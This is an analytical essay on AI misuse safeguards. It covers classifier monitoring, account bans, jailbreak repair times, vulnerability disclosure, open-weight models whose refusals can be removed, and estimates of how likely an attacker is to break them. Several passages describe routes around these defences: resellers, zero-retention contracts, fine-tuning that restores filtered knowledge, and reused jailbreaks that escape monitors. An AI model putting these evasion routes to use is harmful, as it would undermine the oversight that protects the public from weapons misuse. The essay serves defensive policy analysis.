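Most published safeguard tests stop when someone finds a jailbreak. A real attacker would then have to use it, probably for dozens of questions over weeks or months, without losing access. In that time the developer might notice the traffic, ban the account, tell the police or fix the weakness.

Suppose an expert needs seven hours to break each of two systems. One developer notices and fixes the weakness in a day, and the other takes three months. An attacker would have enough time for a long project only on the second system.

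### From a flagged message to a ban

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology, chemistry or hacking, and a slower reasoning model to decide which answers to block. If an account reaches a set level of risk, OpenAI may give it a deeper automated review and sometimes a human one. One warning sign is repeated requests for practical biological or chemical help that OpenAI's policy forbids.

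Before banning an account, OpenAI can watch it more closely, block more of its requests, ask the user to apply for vetted access, or cut off advanced biological help. The thresholds for each step vary by product and change over time, so outsiders can't work out how many flags lead to a ban.

Banning a user is harder when many people share an account. A company that builds an app on OpenAI's models may send the requests of thousands of users through one account. OpenAI lets such companies label each user's traffic so it can act against one person without cutting off the rest.

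Developers need several stages of review because real attackers are rare. Suppose ten of every 10 million conversations are attempts to get help with a weapon. A monitor that flagged 90% of those attempts and 0.05% of everything else would produce nine correct flags and about 5,000 false ones. Banning every flagged user would remove more than 500 innocent people for each attacker. Further review can separate the attackers from the innocent users, but it gives the attackers more time.

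### How much the monitors catch

OpenAI tested Astra's monitor on difficult examples that specialists had checked, including borderline cases from real traffic, conversations from its investigations team, and synthetic conversations for types of misuse that OpenAI had not seen. OpenAI found that the monitor's reasoning model did about as well as the one in GPT-5.5's monitor.

A test like this can show whether one monitor is better than another, but not what share of real misuse either one catches. The examples from investigators are conversations that OpenAI had already noticed, so they can't include a jailbreak that has escaped every check so far.

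Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions, producing 10,000 test prompts. Its live classifiers blocked either the prompt or the answer in 99.7% of cases. About 30 prompts got through, and slower monitoring of stored conversations would have to catch attacks like these, but Anthropic's safeguards report gives no detection rate for it.

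Even a weak monitor could catch someone who attacks repeatedly. If it had an independent 5% chance of flagging each harmful conversation, it would have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of flagging at least one in 50. But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because an attacker who reuses a jailbreak also reuses whatever hid it from the monitor the first time. If the monitor can't detect that jailbreak at all, it may miss all 50 conversations.

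### How many people developers ban or report

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), almost eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The totals cover every kind of violation, from fraud to using Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and don't show how many bans involved biology. Users appealed 398,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000, or about 11%.

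Anthropic has published more about hackers than about biological misuse. It studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity over one year. The closest equivalent for biology, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes five cases of research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

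Even a published count of biological bans could miss some of these cases. In two of the five, Anthropic's classifier allowed most of the work because it aims to stop novices from getting help with known weapons, and these researchers were studying new compounds. Anthropic banned them for using Claude from unsupported countries, so a count sorted by the rule broken would list their accounts as location violations rather than biological ones.

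The best public figure for OpenAI comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation. Hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons since the summer of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Some got step-by-step answers that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. OpenAI then suspended the accounts but reported none of the users to the authorities.

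OpenAI says it tells the police when it identifies an imminent and credible risk of harm, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. US law doesn't generally require AI companies to report dangerous requests. Waiting for an imminent risk makes sense when someone threatens to attack a school tomorrow, but it works poorly for a weapons project that might take months, because the person might no longer need the model by the time the danger looked imminent.

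OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). OpenAI gave no breakdown, so the number of biological cases could be zero. Anthropic shared its findings with government authorities in at least one of its five cases.

### Attackers who come back

Anthropic's case studies are strong evidence that a ban may delay a determined user by only a few days. In May 2026, its classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. The company banned the linked accounts, worked with partners to take down the network that hid the users' location, and warned other AI companies whose models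 were affected.

The operator regained access within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm, and a platform with paying customers is better organised than most lone attackers. But a violent group could buy access from a reseller like this one without building anything.

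Resellers also make suspicious behaviour harder to spot. In another case, more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude through a single account within days. A monitor that checks one account's requests for a pattern would process all those customers' requests together. One customer drafted a whole grant application in about an hour, probably less time than a human reviewer would need to get to the account.

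Some customers have contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their conversations. This protects confidential work but leaves no stored messages for a slower monitor to check. The platform in the first case used such a service to hide its content, and after the bans its users kept reaching Claude through partners with the same terms. Anthropic now thinks that to offer advanced biological help safely, it needs to retain some data and check users and their institutions. That is a reasonable response to these cases, although it reduces privacy for many legitimate researchers.

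Live classifiers can block requests without stored records or knowing who the user is, and they worked better than bans in some of these cases. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked the work, so it moved to the company's weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got little more than clerical help with planning and data analysis. A working jailbreak would have bypassed the classifiers and left only monitoring and bans.

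### Repairing the weakness

Banning one user of a jailbreak does not stop others from using it. To block the jailbreak itself, Anthropic can have language models write many variations of the reported attack and then retrain its classifier on them. Training takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation takes another hour or two, but deploying the new classifier can take days. Anthropic says simple repairs often take one to ten days in all. If an attack exposes a basic design flaw, the repair may take weeks or months.

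The main risk of a quick repair is that it blocks the reported wording but not the idea behind it. Anthropic tested for this with about 16,000 prompts from its first bounty. It split them by date, retrained a classifier on variations of the earlier attacks, and tested the classifier on the later ones. The later attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

This is good evidence that retraining can stop more than exact copies. But both halves came from the same bounty, so many of the later prompts were probably refinements of earlier ones by the same people. An attacker with a new idea might do much better. If the halves were equal in size, about 42 of the later prompts still worked, and a real attacker would build on those.

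OpenAI retests new models against old attacks. For Astra, it reports no material loss of resistance to the jailbreaks in its collection. It also tried systematic variations of known attacks, which better show whether a fix blocks only the original attack, and reports that none produced a working exploit on its hacking benchmark. When OpenAI searched for new methods, it found more jailbreaks that produced help with hacking. It added defences against these jailbreaks and is still testing those defences.

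There is some indirect evidence of narrow repairs elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that FAR.AI jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by combining simple, public techniques. The developers could have known about each technique in advance, yet the combinations still worked. This doesn't prove that either developer had tried to block the techniques, and neither has published a before-and-after test that would settle the question.

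#### Repairs before and after release

After its rounds of testing with OpenAI in 2025, AISI thought the full moderation system had become substantially stronger, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). That assessment carries more weight than OpenAI's own would, because AISI was trying to break the system. OpenAI doesn't say how many of AISI's reported weaknesses it had fixed before GPT-5 came out.

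Other accounts of repairs before release are similarly incomplete. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had an effective remedy for every jailbreak its testers had found, but did not say it had applied them all. OpenAI said GPT-5.5's safeguards blocked every verified serious biological jailbreak at launch, but did not say how many there were. Retesting is also not always possible. A configuration problem kept AISI from checking GPT-5.5's final cyber safeguards.

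Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the time developers take to fix jailbreaks to be published for each model. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many leading developers before release. It finds that developers listen to its reports but dispute how serious the jailbreaks are and set their own timetables for fixing them. OpenAI took no more than one business day to fix the weaknesses CAISI found in ChatGPT agent, but these included ordinary software flaws, which are usually easier to correct than a model's response to unfamiliar wording.

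### How long a jailbreak stays usable

In May 2025 Anthropic predicted that a highly effective universal jailbreak for its protected models would be publicly available on no more than 10–20% of days. It doesn't appear to have published a measurement to compare with this forecast.

The forecast depends on how often new jailbreaks appear as well as on how quickly Anthropic can fix them. If their periods of use don't overlap,

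share of days exposed = days each jailbreak stays usable ÷ days between new jailbreaks

Slow repairs can undo much of the benefit of safeguards that are hard to break. If each jailbreak stayed usable for five days, a new one could appear every 50 days and attackers would still have access on only one day in ten. If noticing and fixing each jailbreak took 30 days, new ones would have to be at least 300 days apart to keep access that low.

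An attacker with access on only one day in ten could still benefit by saving up questions and asking dozens of them on the day a jailbreak appeared. But they couldn't ask about problems that came up after the jailbreak was fixed, and Anthropic expects novices to run into many such problems. Limiting access to short periods therefore hinders people who need continuing advice more than those who need only one good plan.

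The forecast covers only jailbreaks that anyone could find with an internet search. A secret jailbreak could last much longer, because the developer may learn of it only by catching someone using it. But it might stop working by accident when the developer updates the model or retrains a classifier on something similar. There are no public figures on how long secret jailbreaks last. Anthropic thinks an attacker is unlikely to find one well before bounty hunters and other testers do, but that argument relies on those testers reporting what they find.

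### Jailbreaks nobody reports

Many researchers have nowhere to report a jailbreak. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% offered no way to report a security weakness. Only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. Most of these companies don't build frontier models, but some frontier developers have the same problem.

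Google, for example, directs people to the reporting buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that a user can mark an answer as unsafe but can't describe the method that produced it, and gets no confirmation that anyone has read the report. Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because fixing jailbreaks requires long-term work across several disciplines. Anthropic's retraining test suggests that developers can fix at least some jailbreaks much faster.

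Developers may also have legal reasons to avoid reports. A written warning that a model gave dangerous help could become evidence in a lawsuit if someone later used that help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that this risk could explain some companies' silence, though they have no direct evidence that it has led a developer to ignore a report.

When one jailbreak works on several companies' models, it is unclear whether the confidentiality rules in bounty agreements allow a tester who reports it to one developer to warn the others. If they don't, the first company could fix its own model while the rest remained exposed. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged for its members to share information about weaknesses, but outsiders can't tell how much they use the arrangement.

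#### Borrowing from software security

Software companies have dealt with similar problems for decades. A researcher reports a flaw privately, the company gets a limited time to fix it, and the researcher can then publish. In the UK, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have examined how far this approach suits AI, in work AISI published as *From bugs to bypasses*. According to Professional Security, they drew on the NCSC's existing disclosure guidance and AISI's experience judging a public red-teaming contest.

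Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wants developers to define what counts as a success and deal with known weaknesses before inviting outside reports. It also wants reports to be easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique ID. The NCSC warns that sorting through reports can take a lot of work and that a disclosure programme doesn't make a model safer by itself.

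They leave the hardest questions open, including how to judge severity, how to fix the weaknesses, and how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models. A jailbreak may have no definite location that engineers can patch and check, as a software flaw often does in code. The developer can then only test more variations and see whether any still work.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them, and tell every affected company at the same time. CERT/CC, a US coordination centre, has done this for software since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, although developers don't have to respond.

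Anthropic's system for reporting jailbreaks is already more open for hacking than for biology. Anyone can report a cyber jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and can publish it after agreeing on the timing with the company. Anthropic has also drafted a severity scale for these jailbreaks that adds up four scores, including one for how easily an attacker could obtain the method. A public method gets the top score on that measure, while one that a trusted reporter keeps secret can get zero. This is a sensible way to decide what to fix first, but a leak could suddenly raise a jailbreak's score.

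Public evidence shows that many companies have no reporting channel, but there is less evidence that the confidentiality agreements deter testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that capable testers may be opting out, but the only evidence they cite is critical comments on an online forum, including one from a user who thought signing was "a lot to ask". None of this shows that anyone is using an unreported jailbreak to work on a biological or chemical weapon. Such a case would probably become public only through a ban, an arrest or a leak.

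### Reading time-to-break with bans switched on

AISI's published times probably understate how long an outsider with the same skills would need. OpenAI switched off account bans for AISI's testers, and their later attacks set off many flags while being developed. Suppose an expert sets off ten flags an hour for seven hours, and the developer bans an account after 20. The expert would need four accounts. If each replacement took a day to arrange, the seven hours of work would be spread over more than three days, with a new chance of getting caught each time.

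This protection depends on how quickly the developer bans accounts. If a ban took a week, the expert could finish the whole job on the first account. The reseller platform's return within days suggests that well-organised users may treat bans as a delay. But bans could be enough to stop a beginner who sets off hundreds of flags and doesn't know how to get new accounts.

Someone who receives a finished jailbreak avoids most of these flags, because its developer has already made the failed attempts. Bans therefore hinder finding a jailbreak more than using one. If the finder keeps a jailbreak secret and it also gets past the slower monitors, it could remain useful for months, regardless of how many hours it took to find.

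A better test would continue after the first success. Testers would use ordinary accounts, with bans enforced, and try to get answers to a long series of questions over several weeks. The staff who review accounts wouldn't know which users were testers. The developer would then publish the hours needed to find the jailbreak, the days until someone noticed it, the number of accounts banned, and the days until a fix worked against new variations of it. Anthropic already runs its monitors on bounty traffic, so it could start by publishing how often they detect successful attacks.

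## When an attacker can choose another model

Bans, monitoring and repairs work only while a developer controls access to its model. They do nothing against someone who moves to a less protected competitor, or who downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, where nobody else keeps logs or can close the account. The time-to-break of one well-defended model therefore doesn't settle how hard misuse is. What matters is the easiest model that can do the job:

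attacker's difficulty = lowest time-to-break among models capable enough for the task

Suppose that model A takes seven hours to break, model B takes 30 minutes, and model C, an older open-weight model, takes 15 minutes. If C is capable enough for the attacker's project, the attacker needs only 15 minutes, and making A take ten times as long to break doesn't slow them down. If only A is capable enough, the same improvement raises the time they need from seven hours to 70. An attacker might also use C for most of the project's questions and A for only a few hard ones, which would leave A's developer with fewer suspicious requests to notice.

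### How widely protection varies

Davies says his team takes about 30 minutes to break some providers' latest models and about five hours to break others. The UK AI Security Institute also compares models on biological misuse alone, so differences between topics can't explain the gap. This roughly tenfold gap is smaller than the 40-fold rise in effort between two systems released six months apart, but it may matter more to an attacker, who can choose the easier model.

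AISI's experts also broke open-weight models very quickly, in about the same time as the less well defended closed ones. According to the written summary of Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise, although he did not give that figure in the talk. If the comparison is with a system that takes five hours to break, the figure implies about 20 minutes for an open-weight model. Even 20 minutes overstates the difficulty, because someone who has the weights can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any separate classifier. The developer can't repair copies already downloaded.

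AISI attributes the differences between providers mostly to investment in defences, but also to which systems companies choose to defend most strongly. A developer could therefore protect its best model well and still leave another of its products easier to break.

A model's capability is only weakly linked to its resistance to attack, so an attacker may find one that is both capable and poorly defended.

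### Results for other developers

Independent tests of other developers' models show that an attacker who fails with one model may succeed with another, but they use different questions and standards, so they don't rank the models. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for chemical weapons on only two of the four models it tested, Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for biological weapons on any of the four, so its results don't suggest that any of them would be easier to misuse for that purpose.

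In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every harmful request they made directly, but their three attacks succeeded 98–100% of the time in every domain, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The attacks took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes of an attacker's time. The quickest reused a public jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model without changes.

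The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology and chemistry. Its perfect refusal rate on direct requests therefore did not show what a slightly persistent user could get from it. The 15 minutes are comparable to the 10 minutes AISI took with a known attack, not the seven hours it took with a new one.

Attackers may not need to jailbreak some models. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, refused none of its dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This suggests that GLM-5.2 would rarely refuse someone who didn't mention a harmful purpose. It doesn't show that the model would help with an openly stated weapons project, because dual-use tasks also have legitimate purposes.

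*Guardrails Under Test* covers more developers. It reports a 2026 pilot in which Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies terrorists' use of technology, put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. They included models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The testers used no jailbreaks and asked each question once. Even so, 15 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what the testers found in their own web searches.

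One such answer is a low threshold when each model gave about 90 on average. The category also includes explosives, so some of the 15 may have given nothing useful on biology or chemistry. Two of the 27 were versions without safety training, which complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The headline figures combine all the models, so they don't show how Meta's or Mistral's models performed.

The safest models in the pilot were Anthropic's Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. *Guardrails Under Test* concludes that "open against closed is not the fault line". That is true for users who leave the models unmodified, but not for those willing to modify the weights, because they can remove Falcon3's refusals. In one case, researchers spent less than $200 to cut an open model's refusal rate to about 1%. Removing refusals can make a model less capable, though,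 and it is not publicly known whether the newest and largest open-weight models would resist it. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, no major laboratory that publishes weights has answered that question.

Government tests don't fill this gap for Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights came out in July 2026. The joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) focused on the model's cyber capabilities, and cyber results are weak evidence about biology.

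### How far behind open-weight models are

Easy access to models matters less if they are too weak to help. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

The estimate uses an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. This method favors open-weight models, which can count as having caught up while still scoring slightly lower. If the open-weight model must score higher, the lag grows to six months.

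The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags for hacking and for reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly than for general capability.

| Skill | Lag | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| General capability | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI, May 2026 |
| General capability, on another index | 4 months | UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 |
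| Long software and research tasks | Up to 8 months | UK AI Security Institute, December 2025 |
| Cyber | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 through most of 2025 | AISI, July 2026 |
| Cyber, on Epoch AI's index | 6–7 months | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
| Visual reasoning about furniture | About 7 months | Epoch AI, September 2026 |
| Cyber and biology tasks, GLM-5.2 only | "A few months" | SaferAI, according to The Next Web |

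The only biological figure in the table is vague and covers one model. There are reasons for thinking the true lag in weapons-relevant skills is longer than four months and for thinking it is shorter.

One reason the lag may be longer is that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more for the public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. It also warns that outside companies may run open-weight models badly in private tests, which would exaggerate the gap. Open-weight models may also be weak at practical laboratory help. In mid-2024, models began to beat experts at troubleshooting experiments from written descriptions, but AISI did not see them do so with images until mid-2025. If the furniture result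 holds more generally, open-weight models could be slower to catch up on skills that depend on images.

Further training could shorten the lag, because benchmarks measure open-weight models as their developers released them, and anyone with the data and expertise can train a model to be better at one subject. For specialised biological tools, such as models that predict how a mutation will affect a protein, there may be no lag, because developers typically publish the weights from the start.

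The lag between closed and open-weight models also only delays attackers' access to dangerous capabilities. If models become useful for weapons work at some fixed level of capability, open-weight models only have to reach that level, however far ahead the newest closed models are. Claude Opus 4, the first model for which Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections, in May 2025, scores 143.4 on Epoch AI's index. A version of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B released two months later scores 145.8. Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scores 151.6, slightly above GPT-5 as well.

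If general capability is even a rough guide to skill in biology, these scores suggest that people can now download models about as capable as Opus 4, the model that first prompted Anthropic to take these precautions. The scores are uncertain, though, and Anthropic protected Opus 4 only as a precaution. AISI could test this by removing the refusals from open-weight models and measuring their lag on its private biology tasks. It has already measured this lag for cyber.

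### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Developers of open-weight models have one safeguard that users can't simply switch off. They can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Safeguards added after training had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning (further training meant to undo them).

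Filtering can be over 100 times as durable as earlier safeguards. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that restoring the lost performance took up to 10,000 steps. They estimate that 10,000 steps would cost less than $100 in computing time if the attacker already had a suitable dataset.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, tested protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. Biologists use these models to predict a protein's properties. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, some on all the proteins in a large public collection and others on the same collection with viral proteins removed.

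The filter worked as intended. As the models grew from the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered ones became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, and the filtered ones made only 36% of that improvement. For other proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones, so filtering had very little effect on legitimate users of non-viral predictions.

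Fine-tuning on the missing data then restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, the most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. Larger models cost more to restore, so cost could become an obstacle for much larger ones, but most specialised biological models are smaller than frontier systems. AISI calls the filter "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

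Like the query fees for a jailbreak, the $79 excludes labour. It also excludes the cost of finding and preparing the data, which Maiwald and colleagues consider small for proteins because most of the relevant sequences are public. Their tests measure predictions about viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm. The result matters more for attackers with scientific training, because a novice would have little use for a restored protein model.

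Since filtering alone is not enough, Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models or to the data. Controlling the models may be difficult because coding agents (AI systems that write and run software) might be able to rebuild them. *ReproBAIT* (2026) tested whether agents could rebuild three biological tools from published descriptions. They came close to the original on one and matched or beat the published results on another, but no attempt clearly succeeded on the third. The agents were given training resources that an attacker would have to obtain. Both studies therefore point towards controlling data, though that works only for data that isn't already public.

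### Are strong safeguards still worth having?

If an attacker can finish the same project with a model that takes 15 minutes to break, making Claude or ChatGPT take hours longer to break achieves nothing except more false alarms for biologists. *The Open-Weight Problem* argues more moderately that open-weight models deserve at least as much attention as access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's closed models.

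Strong safeguards are pointless only if a poorly protected model is already good enough at every step where the attacker would otherwise get stuck, and newer models add little that a weapons project needs. The attacker must also be able to run that poorly protected model. The largest open-weight models are far too big for a home computer, but a company in a permissive country could host one with its refusals removed.

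This argument is fairly persuasive for the kind of help that models gave in 2025, since open-weight models have caught up with those systems on general benchmarks. It is much weaker for any additional help the newest models can give, because nobody has shown that an open-weight model could help well-resourced attackers as much as Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could without safeguards.

The UK AI Security Institute accepts that safeguards can't contain a capability forever, because the cost of building a model with that capability falls quickly. But it argues that strong defences on the most capable and widely used systems still provide time to adapt. It calls this time an "adaptation buffer", which runs from when defenders know about or anticipate a capability to when malicious users can exploit it in practice. During that period, governments can strengthen rules, society can become more resilient,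 and people can put the same capability to good use.

The buffer exists only if closed models stay ahead in the skills that matter for weapons and every frontier developer protects its models well. AISI's own comparison of 30 minutes with five hours casts doubt on the second condition. If a developer with weak safeguards matches the best model after two months, the buffer lasts two months, even if open-weight models take six to catch up. The buffer also helps only if someone uses the time it provides.

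A few months is short for building most physical defences, but the buffer can reduce risk even if it ends before they are ready. Suppose a defence takes 24 months to build, starting when a closed model first gains a dangerous capability. Without effective safeguards, attackers could use the capability for all 24 months. A six-month buffer would cut that to 18 months, and a two-month buffer to 22. Defenders could gain more time by starting before the model's release, since developers often know what a model can do during testing. Each new capability also starts a new buffer, so good safeguards on the newest models can keep attackers some months behind even if every older model is easy to break.

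## What the figures say about a determined non-state group

A safeguard that stops one attacker may barely slow another. No published test appears to have used people who closely resemble a violent group, so any estimate for such a group has to adjust for how it differs from the testers in jailbreaking skill, time to keep trying, access, fear of getting caught, and ability to recognise a wrong answer.

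### How attackers compare with testers

A lone novice has little or no relevant training and little money. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* limits the novice's budget to $30,000. A small group may have one technically able member. A funded organisation, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, can recruit specialists and keep working for years. The entries for attackers in the table below are rough judgements, not measurements.

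| | Jailbreaking skill | Time | Access | Fear of detection | Ability to check answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's experts | Professional | Hours to months | Often inside information, with bans off | None | Good, with specialists on the team |
| Bounty testers | Mixed, some excellent | Mostly tens of hours each | Permission to attack, sometimes a description of the system | None | A grader often tells them |
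| Lone novice | Low | Weeks or months | Ordinary account | High | Poor |
| Small group with one able member | Depends on the member | Months | A few ordinary accounts | High | Depends on the member |
| Funded organisation | Can recruit or pay for it | Years | Many accounts, perhaps through resellers | High, but it may accept the risk | Better, if leaders listen to their scientists |

Fear of detection can greatly slow an attacker even if the safeguards are no harder to break. If a jailbreak takes 300 failed attempts to develop, a tester might make them all in a day. An attacker who dares to make only ten a day would need a month, and the developer might fix the weakness in that time.

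A small group whose only specialist is a virologist could spot many of the errors in a jailbroken model's answers but might be no better than novices at getting past the classifiers. A group whose only specialist is a skilled jailbreaker might get past them in a day and not notice that the jailbreak had ruined the model's scientific answers. AISI's team has both kinds of specialist, so its times may understate how long either group would need.

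Some able attackers don't need a model. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* found only one successful bioterrorist attack with a highly dangerous pathogen in that period, the anthrax letters of 2001. Investigators attributed the letters to a US bioweapons researcher who had stolen a sample from his own laboratory. A chatbot's safeguards would have made little difference to someone who already had the skill and the material.

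### What Aum Shinrikyo had, and what it achieved

The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with sarin, a nerve agent. It had also tried for years to make biological weapons. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the nonproliferation scholar Bleek calls this the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme discovered so far. He relies mainly on *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), a study he helped research in its early stages. That study is based on interviews with key members of the cult, some of them on death row.

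The biological programme ran from 1990 to 1993, with a break of more than a year. About a dozen members of the inner circle carried out the cult's attacks and other serious crimes. Ordinary members helped staff its weapons facilities, probably often without knowing their purpose. The head of the biological work had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a doctor. The cult spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, but Bleek doesn't give a separate budget for biology or a total number of staff.

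The cult's biological weapons effort is not known to have harmed anyone. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* reports that the cult tried and failed ten times to use biological agents in a city, despite its "considerable wealth and scientific expertise".

Aum had scientists and money but still showed poor judgement. The cult released its first product even though the mice it was tested on showed no ill effects. In 1993 it began mass-producing a second agent without evidence that its strain was dangerous. Bleek describes a cult with short attention spans and little patience for technical problems. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied the cult's nuclear and chemical projects, blame fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and a capricious leadership. A group that ignores its own failed tests might also ignore a model's correct advice.

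Fear of detection delayed the cult's weapons work for far longer than any published jailbreak has taken. The cult avoided ordering biological samples from legitimate suppliers, apparently because it feared investigators could trace them. In the autumn of 1990, police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police didn't know about the weapons work, but the cult expected a raid, dismantled its chemical and biological facilities, and did not resume the biological work until 1992.

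This is some support for account enforcement, since a group that believes somebody is watching may stop even if nobody is. But an arrest is much more frightening than a blocked message. The police missed a better opportunity later, in 1993, when neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings. Officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

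One cult is a weak basis for generalising about violent groups, and there are few other cases. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) describes al Qaeda's attempt to obtain anthrax in Afghanistan as mildly serious, badly carried out and fruitless. *The 1984 Rajneeshee Bioterrorism Attack* cites an estimate that biological attacks make up 0.02% of terrorist attacks.

### An attacker with 200 hours to spend

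How likely an attacker is to find a jailbreak depends heavily on which testers they resemble. Assume that each attacker has a constant chance of success per hour, so that waiting times follow an exponential distribution. Someone who needs m hours on average and works for t hours will then succeed with probability

P = 1 − e^(−t/m)

An attacker with 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, is almost certain to succeed if they resemble AISI's experts, who need a mean of seven hours. Their chance of failure is e^(−200/7), or less than one in a trillion. If they resemble the crowd in Anthropic's public challenge, with a mean of 3,700 hours, their chance of success is 1 − e^(−200/3,700), or about 5.3%. If one attacker in ten resembles the experts and the rest resemble the crowd, the average chance of success is (0.1 × 100%) + (0.9 × 5.3%), or about 15%.

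| Hours available | Resembles AISI's experts | Resembles the public-challenge crowd | Average if one in ten is an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 94% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 5% | 15% |
| 2,000 | Almost 100% | 42% | 48% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 93% | 94% |

The two means come from different systems, and the tests used different definitions of success. The table therefore illustrates how skill affects the odds but doesn't predict how any real system would perform.

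Both means are also very uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute's figure comes from a single test that took over seven hours. If that was one draw from an exponential distribution, the 95% interval for the true mean runs from about two hours to about 280. Even at 280 hours, an attacker with 200 hours would have about an even chance of success. The crowd's figure rests on one universal jailbreak, and its interval of 660 to 146,000 hours would give the same attacker a chance of between 26% and 0.1%.

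The formula also assumes, unrealistically, that attackers learn nothing as they work and that everyone succeeds eventually. The winners of the public challenge all needed at least 33 hours, so the formula probably overstates the chance that people like them would succeed in the first day or two. Some novices might never succeed.

#### Why one skilled member matters so much

The 15% is the average for attackers who work alone, and it is far too low for a group in which one member in ten is an expert. If ten people share the 200 hours equally, the expert works 20 of them. The group's chance of success is 1 − e^(−(20/7 + 180/3,700)), or about 95%, almost all of it due to the expert.

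Averaging the times before using the formula causes a different error, because the average hides the few attackers who are most likely to succeed. If one attacker in ten needs seven hours and the others need 3,700, the mean is about 3,331 hours, and the formula gives a 6% chance of success instead of 15%. Developers and AISI should publish the spread of times across testers as well as the mean.

Groups can also choose their members. If one person in ten had the skill, a group of ten people who joined at random would have a 65% chance of including at least one person with it (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Recruiting for the skill could raise that chance, and accepting only trusted believers might lower it.

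#### Adding bans

The figures in the table do not include the effect of bans. Suppose that bans permanently remove attackers at a constant rate, after 20 hours of work on average. An attacker with plenty of time then succeeds before being banned with probability 20/(20 + m), where m is the average number of hours the attacker would need to succeed without bans. That probability is 74% for someone who resembles AISI's experts and 0.5% for someone who resembles the crowd. The average for the mixed population falls from 15% to about 8%.

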